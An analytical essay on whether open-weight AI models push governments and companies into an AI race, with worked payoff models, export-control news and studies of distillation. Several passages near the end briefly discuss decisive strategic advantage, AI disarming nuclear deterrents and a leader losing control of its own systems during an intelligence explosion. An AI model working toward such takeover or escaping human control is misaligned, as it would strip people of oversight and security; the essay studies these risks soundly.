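In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, which gave foreign governments a reason to worry about later versions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the criteria include training with 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's top ten models. The draft would restrict the export of weights, which foreigners could keep, but not access through websites and apps, which a supplier can switch off.

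It is less clear that Beijing wants to use this power. Exporters had to register immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that within a week an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, and that companies could carry on commercialising as usual. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist concluded that Beijing wasn't stopping the outflow but was making clear that it could.

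Companies can hold back weights too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without its weights. All this evidence makes a positive p reasonable for the strongest future models, but it isn't enough to determine whether p is 0.02 or 0.2, and the case for a national model depends heavily on that difference.

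### South Korea and Japan

South Korea launched a competition in June 2025 to build homegrown models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. The scoring suggests the government cares about usefulness. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points and the judgments of experts and users for 60, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). The ministry dropped Motif Technologies, whose model had done well on global benchmarks, because it rated lower on usability. But the margins were tiny, so this is only weak evidence about what the government wants.

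The government then planned a much larger project, described in the Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open models. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Nvidia processors and 800 billion for training data, and participating companies would have to match the state's money. By comparison, the three teams left in the older competition were to get processors worth about 120 billion won over six months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained the change by saying that models had improved much faster since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April and that the gap had widened.

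If Korea only matches the best open model, it will have no lead to charge for, so its plan needs another justification, such as access or what its engineers would learn. Suppose access is the only motive and the probability of a cutoff, p, is 0.2. The 4.7 trillion won then pays off only if the new model would be worth at least 23.5 trillion won more to Koreans during a cutoff than the older open models they had saved. Including the companies' share of the cost would raise that threshold.

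The government seems to hope for more than insurance, though. It chose to buy equity so that the public could share in the returns, which will be small if customers can get an equally good model for free. According to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026), President Lee Jae Myung told parliament in November that the aim was "world-leading performance" and called the model "a national strategic asset". An asset can be strategic because it protects supply or because it brings power over others, so it's unclear from the phrase which he values.

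The plan would also replace one dependence with another. Korea would rely less on Chinese weights, but most of the money would go on chips designed by an American company. Those chips would keep working if relations worsened, just as downloaded weights would, but Korea might not get the next generation.

Japan's programme is closer to what the government in the derivation would do. Its industry ministry is giving 387.3 billion yen to a project led by Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and others, to develop a model for controlling robots. *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that the ministry wants to make the model widely available to Japanese companies and help the country catch up with the United States and China. Support could reach 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, depending on progress. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion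 AI initiative*, describes the programme as an effort to rely less on American and Chinese technology.

AI for robots may do more for prosperity than another general chatbot would. A lead matters to a Japanese factory only if the model works better with its machines than the best open model does. Noetra plans to train on data from manufacturers that foreign developers may not have, and to produce an improved version every year. A country that fears losing access to later versions of foreign models needs those updates, because a single national model would go out of date just as a saved copy of DeepSeek would.

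## What changes if a government wants a decisive lead over its rivals?

A government that cares only about its citizens' prosperity responds to a better open model in roughly the same way as Taylor's company. But a commenter who disagreed with Taylor (who posts as jessicata) in 2024 suggested that a government might expect the first country or coalition with a lead of size X over everyone else to be able to beat the others in any kind of competition and take over the world. A government that wants such a decisive lead may speed up or slow down when open models improve, depending mainly on how large its lead already is.

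### A prize for opening a gap

Under a literal reading of this payoff, a lead below X is worth nothing, and a lead of X or more is worth the whole prize. Suppose X is 10. A government that leads by 8 would win the prize by paying for an upgrade that adds 4. If a better open model first cut its lead to 5, the same upgrade would raise the lead only to 9, and the government would have no reason to pay for it.

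The commenter also mentioned a fuzzy version that allows for uncertainty. Neither the commenter nor Taylor wrote down a formula, but a natural one multiplies the prize V by a logistic probability, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to near one:

U(L) = V × 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − X)/s))

L is the government's lead over everyone else, and the spread s determines how gradually its probability of winning rises around X. With X = 10 and s = 2, a lead of 4 gives the government about a 5% chance of winning, a lead of 10 gives it 50%, and a lead of 16 gives it about 95%. The table shows how many percentage points three upgrades add to the government's chance of winning.

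| Upgrade | Points added | Points added if a better open model first cuts the lead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From a lead of 4 to 6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| From a lead of 10 to 12 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| From a lead of 12 to 14 | 15.0 | 23.1 |

The payoff curve is steepest at X, convex below it and concave above it. An open release pushes a government that is well short of X further down the curve, to where it is flatter and an upgrade raises the payoff less. It pushes a government that is past X back towards the steep part, where an upgrade raises the payoff more. The same curvature rule applied to companies. The commenter was right that this is a very different utility function from a company's, but whether open models intensify the race also depends on where governments are relative to X.

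The last row of the table also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Its figures hold if the outcome depends on luck in some future war or crisis. But if X is a fixed number that nobody knows, a government that has reached a lead of 12 without winning knows that X is above 12. An upgrade that extends its lead to 14 would give it about a 56% chance of winning. If a better open model first cuts its lead to 10, the same upgrade only returns it to 12, where it has already failed to win, so the upgrade is worth nothing. On this interpretation, a better open model either weakens the incentive or leaves it unchanged. This may be closer to the original idea, since the commenter spoke of the first country to open the gap.

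A government that has very little idea how large a lead it needs will hardly respond. If s is 10 instead of 2, going from 4 to 6 adds 4.7 points, or 4.4 after the cut, and going from 12 to 14 adds 4.9 points, or 5.0 after the cut. Over this range the payoff is almost a straight line, like that of Taylor's company. A large spread is quite plausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

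An open release can also change how much risk a government takes. Suppose a government can choose between a safe research programme that is certain to give it a lead of 6 and a gamble that is equally likely to give it a lead of 2 or 10. The average lead is the same, but the government wins 12% of the time with the safe programme and 26% with the gamble. If every lead were 8 larger, it would win 88% of the time with the safe programme and only 74% with the gamble. A government that was comfortably ahead might therefore switch to riskier research after a strong open release reduced its lead, even if it didn't spend any more.

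This assumes that the open model is the best model anyone else has. If a rival state has a better private model, improvements in open models don't reduce the lead until they overtake that private model. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so for the American government a lead over the best open model is close to a lead over China, unless Chinese companies withhold their best weights.

### Keeping a rival from winning

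A government may want a lead mainly because it fears that a rival will get a decisive one. A strong open model partly protects such a government. Suppose a rival's best model scores 30 on some measure of capability and the government's own scores 12. The gap is 18, but it shrinks if the government can also use an open model that scores above 12.

| Best open model | Rival's lead over everyone else | Rival's chance of winning |
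|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98% |
| 15 | 15 | 92% |
| 22 | 8 | 27% |

The open model also provides some of the protection that a national model would have provided. A national model at 25 would reduce the rival's lead to 5 and its chance of winning to 8%. That is a drop of 85 percentage points if the best open model is at 15, but only 19 if it is at 22, in which case a frightened government has much less reason to pay for a project of that size.

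However, smaller projects can become more attractive. With the open model at 15, a national model that is one point better would reduce the rival's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. With the open model at 22, the same improvement would reduce it by 9. A government that had given up because it was too far behind might start trying once an open release narrowed the gap enough for each improvement to matter. This resembles the commenter's story about China. The effect doesn't depend on the release making research cheaper, which is a separate reason for a laggard to join in.

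A government may race both because it hopes to win and because it fears being beaten. Suppose two rival states both have models at 20, and whichever moves first can build a model at 30. If open models are weak, the first mover leads by 10 and wins half the time. If the best open model is at 24, the first mover leads by only 6 and wins 12% of the time. Each government compares its chance of winning if it moves first with its chance of being beaten if its rival does, and the open model reduces both. The same thing happened to the company that upgraded to keep a rival out of its market. So when a government thinks its rival will take the lead if it doesn't, a better open model weakens its incentive to race, wherever that government is on the curve.

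The protection fails if something other than the model determines who wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's power is the capability of its best model multiplied by its number of chips, and that the rival has ten times as many chips as the government. While the government uses its own model, the rival is 25 times as powerful. Switching to the open model, with its capability of 22, reduces that to about 14 times, which is still a crushing advantage.

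Military integration raises a similar problem. A government can download an open model in hours, but it may need years to buy drones, connect them to its command systems and train officers to use them. If its rival has already done this, the government still can't use the open model to match it militarily. If neither has done it, the rival's better model may not be much use in a war either.

Open models may also arrive too late. If capability rises by one point a month on the invented scale used here, the average lag of four months that Epoch AI reports is a gap of 4, which gives the leader about a 5% chance of winning. If AI systems began to do much of the research and capability rose by five points a month, the same lag would be a gap of 20, and the leader would almost certainly win. A government that expects such an acceleration therefore has little reason to be reassured that open models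 have kept up so far.

Even a government that values this protection may not want open models, because a release that protects it from one powerful rival also makes the model available to everyone else it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should keep the weights of the most capable systems away from terrorists and small hostile states, and that open models make misuse easier.

### Do states want more, or more than others?

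Scholars of international relations debated a similar question in the late 1980s and early 1990s. One school, neoliberal institutionalism, assumed that states mostly care about absolute gains, meaning what they get themselves. The other, structural realism, held that states largely care about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with others, because there is no world government to protect them from states that become stronger.

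Joseph Grieco gave a well-known version of the realist view in 1988. As Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, recounts it, Grieco thought that a state's fundamental aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative position. A state would turn down a deal that brought it large gains if its partner would gain more. Grieco also proposed a utility function. If a state gains g and its partner gains h, the state's utility is

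U = g − k(h − g)

where k is the state's sensitivity to gaps and is always above zero.

Lieshout showed that the formula doesn't quite match the verbal rule. Suppose a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives the state a utility of 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. It refuses only if k is above about 0.71. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance and still join it, because otherwise a common enemy would destroy it.

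For AI, if g is the value of a government's own model and h is the value of its rival's best one, the formula becomes (1 + k)g − kh. Each improvement in the government's own model is worth 1 + k times as much as it would be to a government that ignored its rival. If a better open model raises h, the government is worse off, but the value of its next improvement stays the same. So a government can care intensely about being ahead and still, like Taylor's company, have the same incentive to upgrade when open models improve. It will spend more than a company would, whether or not open models improve. The unusual responses described above come from the threshold X rather than from a wish to be ahead.

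Relative gains do affect whether a government wants its companies to release open models at all. If a release would bring its own country a gain of 25 and a rival a gain of 60, the government faces the choice in Lieshout's example, and whether it wants the release depends on k, its sensitivity to relative gains.

The number of rivals matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more than two. Suppose that k is 1 and that a state compares itself with the average of its rivals. With one rival, the deal that brings 25 to the state and 60 to the rival is worth 25 − 35 = −10. If the state has four rivals and the other three get nothing, their average gain is only 15, and the deal is worth 25 + 10 = 35, because the state gains on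 the three rivals outside the deal. But if the state releases a model openly, all four rivals can download it, and if each gains 60, the release is again worth −10.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) may offer the most useful answer to Taylor's question. Earlier work had mostly attributed the disagreement between the two schools to different assumptions about what states want. Powell instead used a simple game to link a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces. On this view, a government with ordinary preferences can behave as if it wanted a lead for its own sake.

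Suppose a government wants only prosperity, which is worth 100 to its citizens unless a rival prevails and takes everything. If the rival leads by 15, the expected value to its citizens is about 8. If an open model cuts the rival's lead to 8, the expected value rises to 73. The government doesn't care about rank, but it would give up a lot to close the gap with its rival. A company might have much the same utility function and behave differently because none of its competitors can invade it.

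In their exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco criticized both models. He complained that the assumptions in Snidal's model let Snidal avoid the realist arguments. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other important reasons for a state to be sensitive to gaps.

A lead can also be useful without being decisive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also influence how they settle other disputes. If a lead in AI works in the same way, each increase helps a government do a little better in every negotiation, even when it is far from a decisive lead. If that benefit is proportional to the lead, open models don't affect the incentive it provides,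 and the government has a reason to keep increasing its lead even where the payoff from a decisive lead alone would give it almost none.

Some people think the distinction between absolute and relative gains is unhelpful. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses the 1993 border agreement between China and India. It confirmed the existing line, so China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Both countries may have benefited from the goodwill that the agreement produced, but the division of the territory was still relative. Similarly, two countries can both benefit from using a good AI model, but they can't both have a decisive lead.

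### Could anyone get a decisive lead?

So far we have assumed that some lead would be decisive and that a government could reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a lead exists. They expect AI to become a substitute for workers, so that a country with enough chips could buy labour instead of raising and educating people. They also expect superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up every kind of military research. A country that had it alone might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

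A government could seek two levels of advantage over its rivals. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue them without being able to disarm their nuclear weapons, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome nuclear deterrence. AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. If both levels are possible, the payoff from a larger lead rises steeply at two points instead of one. As the government's lead grows, a better open model can then weaken its incentive to go further, strengthen it, and then weaken and strengthen it again.

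But even these authors think rivals would sabotage a project that came close to dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that fear of this should deter states from trying. An open model that shrinks the leader's advantage would also give rivals less reason to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough for a decisive lead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that gives its owner power over anyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state may instead need to be very far ahead, for example at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. Progress may be continuous enough that a rival one or two levels behind can still defend itself.

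They give several reasons why so large a gap would be hard to open. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, especially since a laggard can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. The laggard can also steal the leader's weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. If these methods fail, the laggard can sabotage the leader. Theft gives one rival the same access to the weights that an open release gives everyone, so if states can steal weights easily, open models add little protection against such a lead.

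Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the stakes with a small game in which only the order of the payoffs matters. The version they attribute to supporters of racing has the same structure as the game in which each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does. Because a decisive lead is uncertain, they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is also what a state gets if neither side races. A state whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. But the two payoffs are only tied, so any small benefit from being ahead, such as the bargaining power in Fearon's model, would restore the original game. Although they also lower the payoff when both race, because of the risk of catastrophe, a state that expects its rival to race would still prefer to race too.

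The main objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view is that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could turn a small lead into a huge one before rivals had time to copy or steal anything. They reply that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no government would have a decisive lead. That is a reason for a government not to want an explosion, but it is a weaker reason to think its rivals would be safe from one.

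The evidence on nuclear weapons is no more conclusive. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues elsewhere that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, while others argue that espionage would soon erode any advantage. But they also cite a warning that a superintelligent AI would have powers people traditionally attributed to gods, and that our speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their work here isn't independent support for the doubts in that paper.

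The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends more on how widely its economy adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, than on whether it developed the technology first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper in which Ding and Allan Dafoe draw on the history of such technologies to argue that states are rather unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which a capable AI model doesn't provide by itself, particularly while progress in robotics remains slow.

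Suppose one country has a model worth 30 wherever people use it, but only a fifth of its economy uses it, so the country gets 6. Another country relies on an open model worth 22 but uses it in half of its economy, so it gets 11. A government that believed wide use mattered this much would spend its money on training workers and rebuilding its ministries and factories around AI. It wouldn't much mind if the best model were free to everyone, provided its own country used the model better than others did. However, the same reasoning weakens the case for open models as protection, because a country that can't put a free model to use isn't much safer for having it.

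Whether a lead could be decisive depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that needed them, but AI systems might be able to reorganise companies, design weapons and run the factories that make them. If they can, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide, and the conquistador comparison becomes more plausible. If people and machinery still limit the pace of adoption, a state would need to keep its lead for years to exploit it, which would be difficult with open models only months behind.

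The doubts seem stronger for leads of the size anyone has now. If X is something like the gap between level 30 and level 15, a few months' lead probably leaves every government on the lower part of the curve, where a better open model reduces the incentive to try for a decisive lead. That conclusion would change if leads grew much faster than they have so far.

Governments also act on their beliefs about X, which may be far from the truth. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which closely resembles the commenter's payoff. But the slogan is weak evidence that his government expects a threshold, because politicians also talk about winning in trade and sport.

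### Companies in winner-take-all markets

The S-shaped curve can also apply to companies. In a winner-take-all market, where all customers end up with one seller, a company's payoff depends on whether its lead is large enough to win. One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that a developer might want the best open model partly to gain future market share, if customers couldn't easily switch between companies' models. Such a developer might accept years of losses to be ahead when customers settle on a model.

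For a company, though, a better open model makes the market less worth winning, because the winner can charge customers only for what its model adds over the best open one. In the example of the company that could train a model worth $30 a day, winning was worth 2,000 when the open model was worth $10 and 1,500 when it was worth $15. If the company can extend its lead over its closest closed rival from 4 to 6, and this raises its chance of winning by 7.2 percentage points, the longer lead is worth 144 with the weaker open model and 108 with the stronger one, even though the lead itself is the same in both cases. A government that wants to avoid domination by another state has no comparable reason to care less about the outcome when open models improve.

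Companies and governments also face different losses. A company that loses a winner-take-all market can close, sell itself or try a different product, and its shareholders lose no more than they invested. A state that falls under a rival's control may not get another chance. A government may therefore accept costs that would bankrupt a company, even if both think they are equally likely to win.

AI may not be a winner-take-all market, since specialisation and limited computing power both make it hard for one company to serve everyone. That could change if one company's systems began to improve themselves much faster than the others', but a government that expects a decisive lead has to make the same assumption.

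A company might also want a decisive lead over both states and competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a decisive advantage as one that a state, a company or any other actor could use to take control of others. Such a company would stand to gain almost exactly what a government would, and it might still want a decisive lead even if a better open model reduced its profits. But it would first have to deal with the government of the country where it keeps its data centres. Realists have long held that, in a crisis, "states remake the rules by which other actors operate", as Lieshout quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A government that took the possibility seriously could seize the company's chips before its lead became decisive, so the company would need either that government's consent or a much larger lead than a state would need.

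## Do open models draw lagging states into the race more than lagging companies?

A better open model makes catching up cheaper for everyone, but it also reduces what a company can earn once it has caught up. If a government's reward shrinks less, the same release could bring lagging governments into the race while lagging companies stay out. This is roughly what the commenter who disagreed with Taylor in 2024 had in mind. The argument depends on four claims:

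1. Open models reduce the cost of catching up for states and companies alike.
2. They also reduce the revenue of a company that catches up.
3. They reduce a state's prize by less, or not at all.
4. The saving is big enough to change a state's entry decision but too small to change a company's.

Suppose a company and a state both lack a frontier model and are considering the $30 model from the earlier example, which costs 900 to train (in millions of dollars, as before). Each would also have to pay for the staff and experiments needed to work out how to train it. That costs another 1,300 if the best open model cost 100 to train, but 500 if it cost 400, because engineers can learn more from a stronger open model. The company would earn 100 × (30 − 10) = 2,000 in the first case and 100 × (30 − 20) = 1,000 in the second. The state values having the model at 1,800 in both cases.

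| | Best open model cost 100 | Best open model cost 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of catching up | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| Company's revenue | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Company's profit from entering | −200 | −400 |
| State's prize | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| State's net gain from entering | −400 | 400 |

The company stays out in both cases, while the state enters only when the open model is strong. A release brings a laggard into the race if it saves more than the laggard's original shortfall plus the reward the laggard loses because of the release. That sum is 400 for the state and 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 for the company, so a saving between 400 and 1,200 brings in only the state.

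The release can even lead a state to enter the race in place of a company. If catching up cost 300 less in both columns, the company would make a profit of 100 with the weak open model and a loss of 100 with the strong one, so the release would keep it out. The state would stay out at first and enter after the release.

### When companies enter too

Taylor replied that the same story would fit a company that had fallen behind, and this is right if the saving is large enough. Suppose the stronger open model removes the whole cost of working out how to train the better model, so that catching up costs only 900. The company then makes a profit of 100 and enters the race along with the state.

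Openness may also help a newcomer find customers. In the model by Xu and colleagues, material that the leading developer published earlier lowers a business's cost of adapting a newcomer's AI model. This cost is divided by 1 + η, where η is the leader's openness, so it halves when η rises from 0 to 1. In an extension, the same material also lowers the cost of staying with the leader, which offsets part of the newcomer's gain.

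A newcomer that catches up by copying has a harder time in the market. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses a company that enters through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The newcomer buys these outputs from the leader at the market price. Each further batch improves its model by less, and the model never becomes as good as the leader's, so the newcomer has to offer more quality for the money to attract any customers. The leader can respond by selling a cheaper distilled version of its own model, which can drive the newcomer out. A government that wants a model for its own ministries or army doesn't face this risk, because it doesn't need customers.

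### Does the state's prize stay the same?

The most questionable assumption in the table is that the state's prize stays at 1,800. A government that wants a decisive lead cares how far its model would be ahead of everyone else's, and everyone else can use the open model. The $30 model is worth $20 more than the weaker open model but only $10 more than the stronger one. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a threshold of 10 and a spread of 2, the release cuts the state's chance of winning from 99% to 50%. A prize worth 1,800 before the release would be worth about 900 after it, so the state would stay out, like the company.

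If a lead of 4 is enough for an even chance of winning, the release lowers the state's chance only to 95%, so its prize is still worth about 1,700 and it enters. The argument therefore holds for a government that thinks a fairly small lead is decisive. A government that only wants to stop a rival with a $30 model also has less to gain by entering, because the open release has already halved the rival's chance of winning when the threshold is 10.

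The release may not change whether a government enters the race if it wants prosperity and fears losing access to the open model. If the government puts the chance of a cutoff at one in five, a national model is worth 2,200 to it before the release and 1,400 after. Catching up costs the same amounts, so the government is indifferent about entering both times. Whether the open model is strong or weak, the government enters if it thinks a cutoff is more likely than one in five and stays out if it thinks a cutoff is less likely.

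A lead may also not last. RAND describes two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence. In one, the advantage erodes as rivals invest and imitate, while in the other the leader may keep it permanently. The first view is a problem for the argument that open models draw laggards into the race, because if imitation is easy enough to bring in one laggard, others can imitate the winner too.

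### Several lagging states

Each additional entrant reduces a state's chance of getting the prize. Suppose two lagging states could enter after the release, and each would have an even chance if both entered. Each could then expect only 900 for a cost of 1,400, so if one enters, the other should stay out. An open release that makes entry attractive to ten governments may therefore not lead all ten to enter.

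But this changes if a state also suffers when another state wins. Suppose it would lose 1,500 if that happened. The table shows what one state can expect.

| | Other state stays out | Other state enters |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | −1,500 |
| Enter before the release | −400 | −2,050 |
| Enter after the release | 400 | −1,250 |

Before the release, each state does better by staying out, whatever the other does, but afterwards each does better by entering. Cheaper entry therefore leads both to enter, and each ends up with −1,250 instead of the 0 it would have had if both had stayed out. Companies don't usually face this problem in the same form, because a company that stays out of a market loses nothing when someone else wins it, unless it already had a business there.

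### How fast diffusion closes a gap

The saving from an open model depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader in the first place. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower during a period when AI increasingly does AI research. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B, the follower's monthly progress is

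dF_B/dt = own research + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and its models improve. The other term, diffusion, is the passage of knowledge from the leader to the follower. It closes a share δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower catches up.

In Gan's calibration, δ is 10.6% and the follower starts six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes.

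A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month, and the follower's own research adds a steady 0.25 points. The follower starts out gaining 1.25 points a month. If the leader had been moving at that speed too, the follower would be eight months behind. But once the leader has halted and the gap is down to 5 points, the follower gains only 0.75 points a month. Under Gan's formula for steady research, with a gap G and own research of a points a month, catching up takes

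ln(1 + δG/a) / δ = ln(1 + 0.1 × 10 / 0.25) / 0.1 ≈ 16 months

An open release doesn't quite fit this equation, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's capability at once, and the release helps much less after that. If the open model is 6 points better than the follower's own, the release immediately closes 60% of the gap. The last 4 points still take 9.6 months, so the release saves only about 40% of the time. The share of time saved is smaller because the follower skips the first 6 points, where diffusion would have helped most.

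Diffusion alone also cannot put a follower in front. If the leader keeps moving at 1.25 points a month, the follower in the example stays 10 points behind. If diffusion became twice as fast, the gap would shrink towards 5 points but no further. The follower could overtake the leader only if its own research were faster than the leader's. A smaller gap might therefore satisfy a laggard that wants protection from a dominant rival, but not one that wants a decisive lead.

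Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the diffusion rate and the follower's own speed to them, so none of the figures measures how much real countries gain from diffusion. The results are also sensitive to these inputs. In a simplified version of the model with steady research, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind.

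Besides open models, diffusion in Gan's model includes publications, staff who change jobs and theft. In the full calibration, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. So even if open models accounted for half of diffusion, ending them would delay this follower by only about three months. Gan also assumes that the follower is already racing, so the equation helps estimate the cost of entry but doesn't show whether a state would choose to enter.

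### What followers have saved

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by copying them. Methods spread quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Copying doesn't explain the whole tenfold difference, because DeepSeek also developed its own methods.

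A developer that knows a method still needs resources to make it work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. The leaders can also read what the followers publish, so open methods help them too.

Distillation seems to save more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Epoch treats that sixfold saving in text as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because distillation was only part of the method.

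A saving of this size would help Taylor's side of the argument. In the worked example, the state enters once the total cost of catching up falls by less than a fifth, from 2,200 to 1,800. The company enters only if the cost falls by more than half, to below 1,000. Both would enter if distillation cut the total cost several-fold, but Epoch's estimate covers only computing power. A follower must also pay for staff, data and the equipment to serve its users, so the total saving could easily be in the range where only a state enters.

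Much of this distillation doesn't depend on open models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its closed model. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek's share of about 150,000 exchanges was too small to matter much, but Moonshot and MiniMax may have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), enough to improve the later stages of training. Distillation still probably wasn't crucial, according to the article, because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's outputs can't replace those.

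Anthropic puts more weight on distillation, saying that Chinese developers have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in American export controls. It has a commercial interest in that view. The White House took a middle position in an April 2026 memorandum, saying that distilled models look comparable on selected tests but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds and points to the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 did much worse on unpublished tasks when CAISI later tested it, a result closer to the White House's description.

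Open models can also serve as teachers, and they have an advantage over closed ones because their owners can't close a user's account or hide the model's reasoning, as developers of closed models now often do. The reasoning can matter a lot. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a small open model scored 3% on a set of school mathematics problems after training on questions and answers alone, but 52–55% after training on worked solutions from three closed models. On a harder set, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to 12–16%. Rich companies use open teachers too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start one stage of training its own model.

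Cursor, which makes software for programmers, is the clearest case of a company entering the race with the help of open weights. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model from the open model Kimi K2.5, which accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model. Cursor then trained it further on code and, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains, rewarded it for solving programming tasks with the company's own tools. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9.

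If computing power were the only cost, cutting the original 2,200 by a quarter would leave 1,650, which would bring in the state from the worked example but not the company. Cursor entered anyway because it expected a different reward. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the model as a strategic necessity, since Cursor competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. A company that already has customers can save what it pays its suppliers, so it may enter when a newcomer with no business to protect would not. This supports Taylor's reply, although Cursor entered one niche and didn't attempt a general frontier model.

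The gap between the cost of such a niche entry and the cost of reaching the frontier may soon widen. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Over the same period, the cost of bringing an open model up to the previous frontier would fall from tens of millions of dollars to single-digit millions. If these scenario projections are roughly right, open models will let almost any government have a good model, but a government that wants the best one will have to pay more every year.

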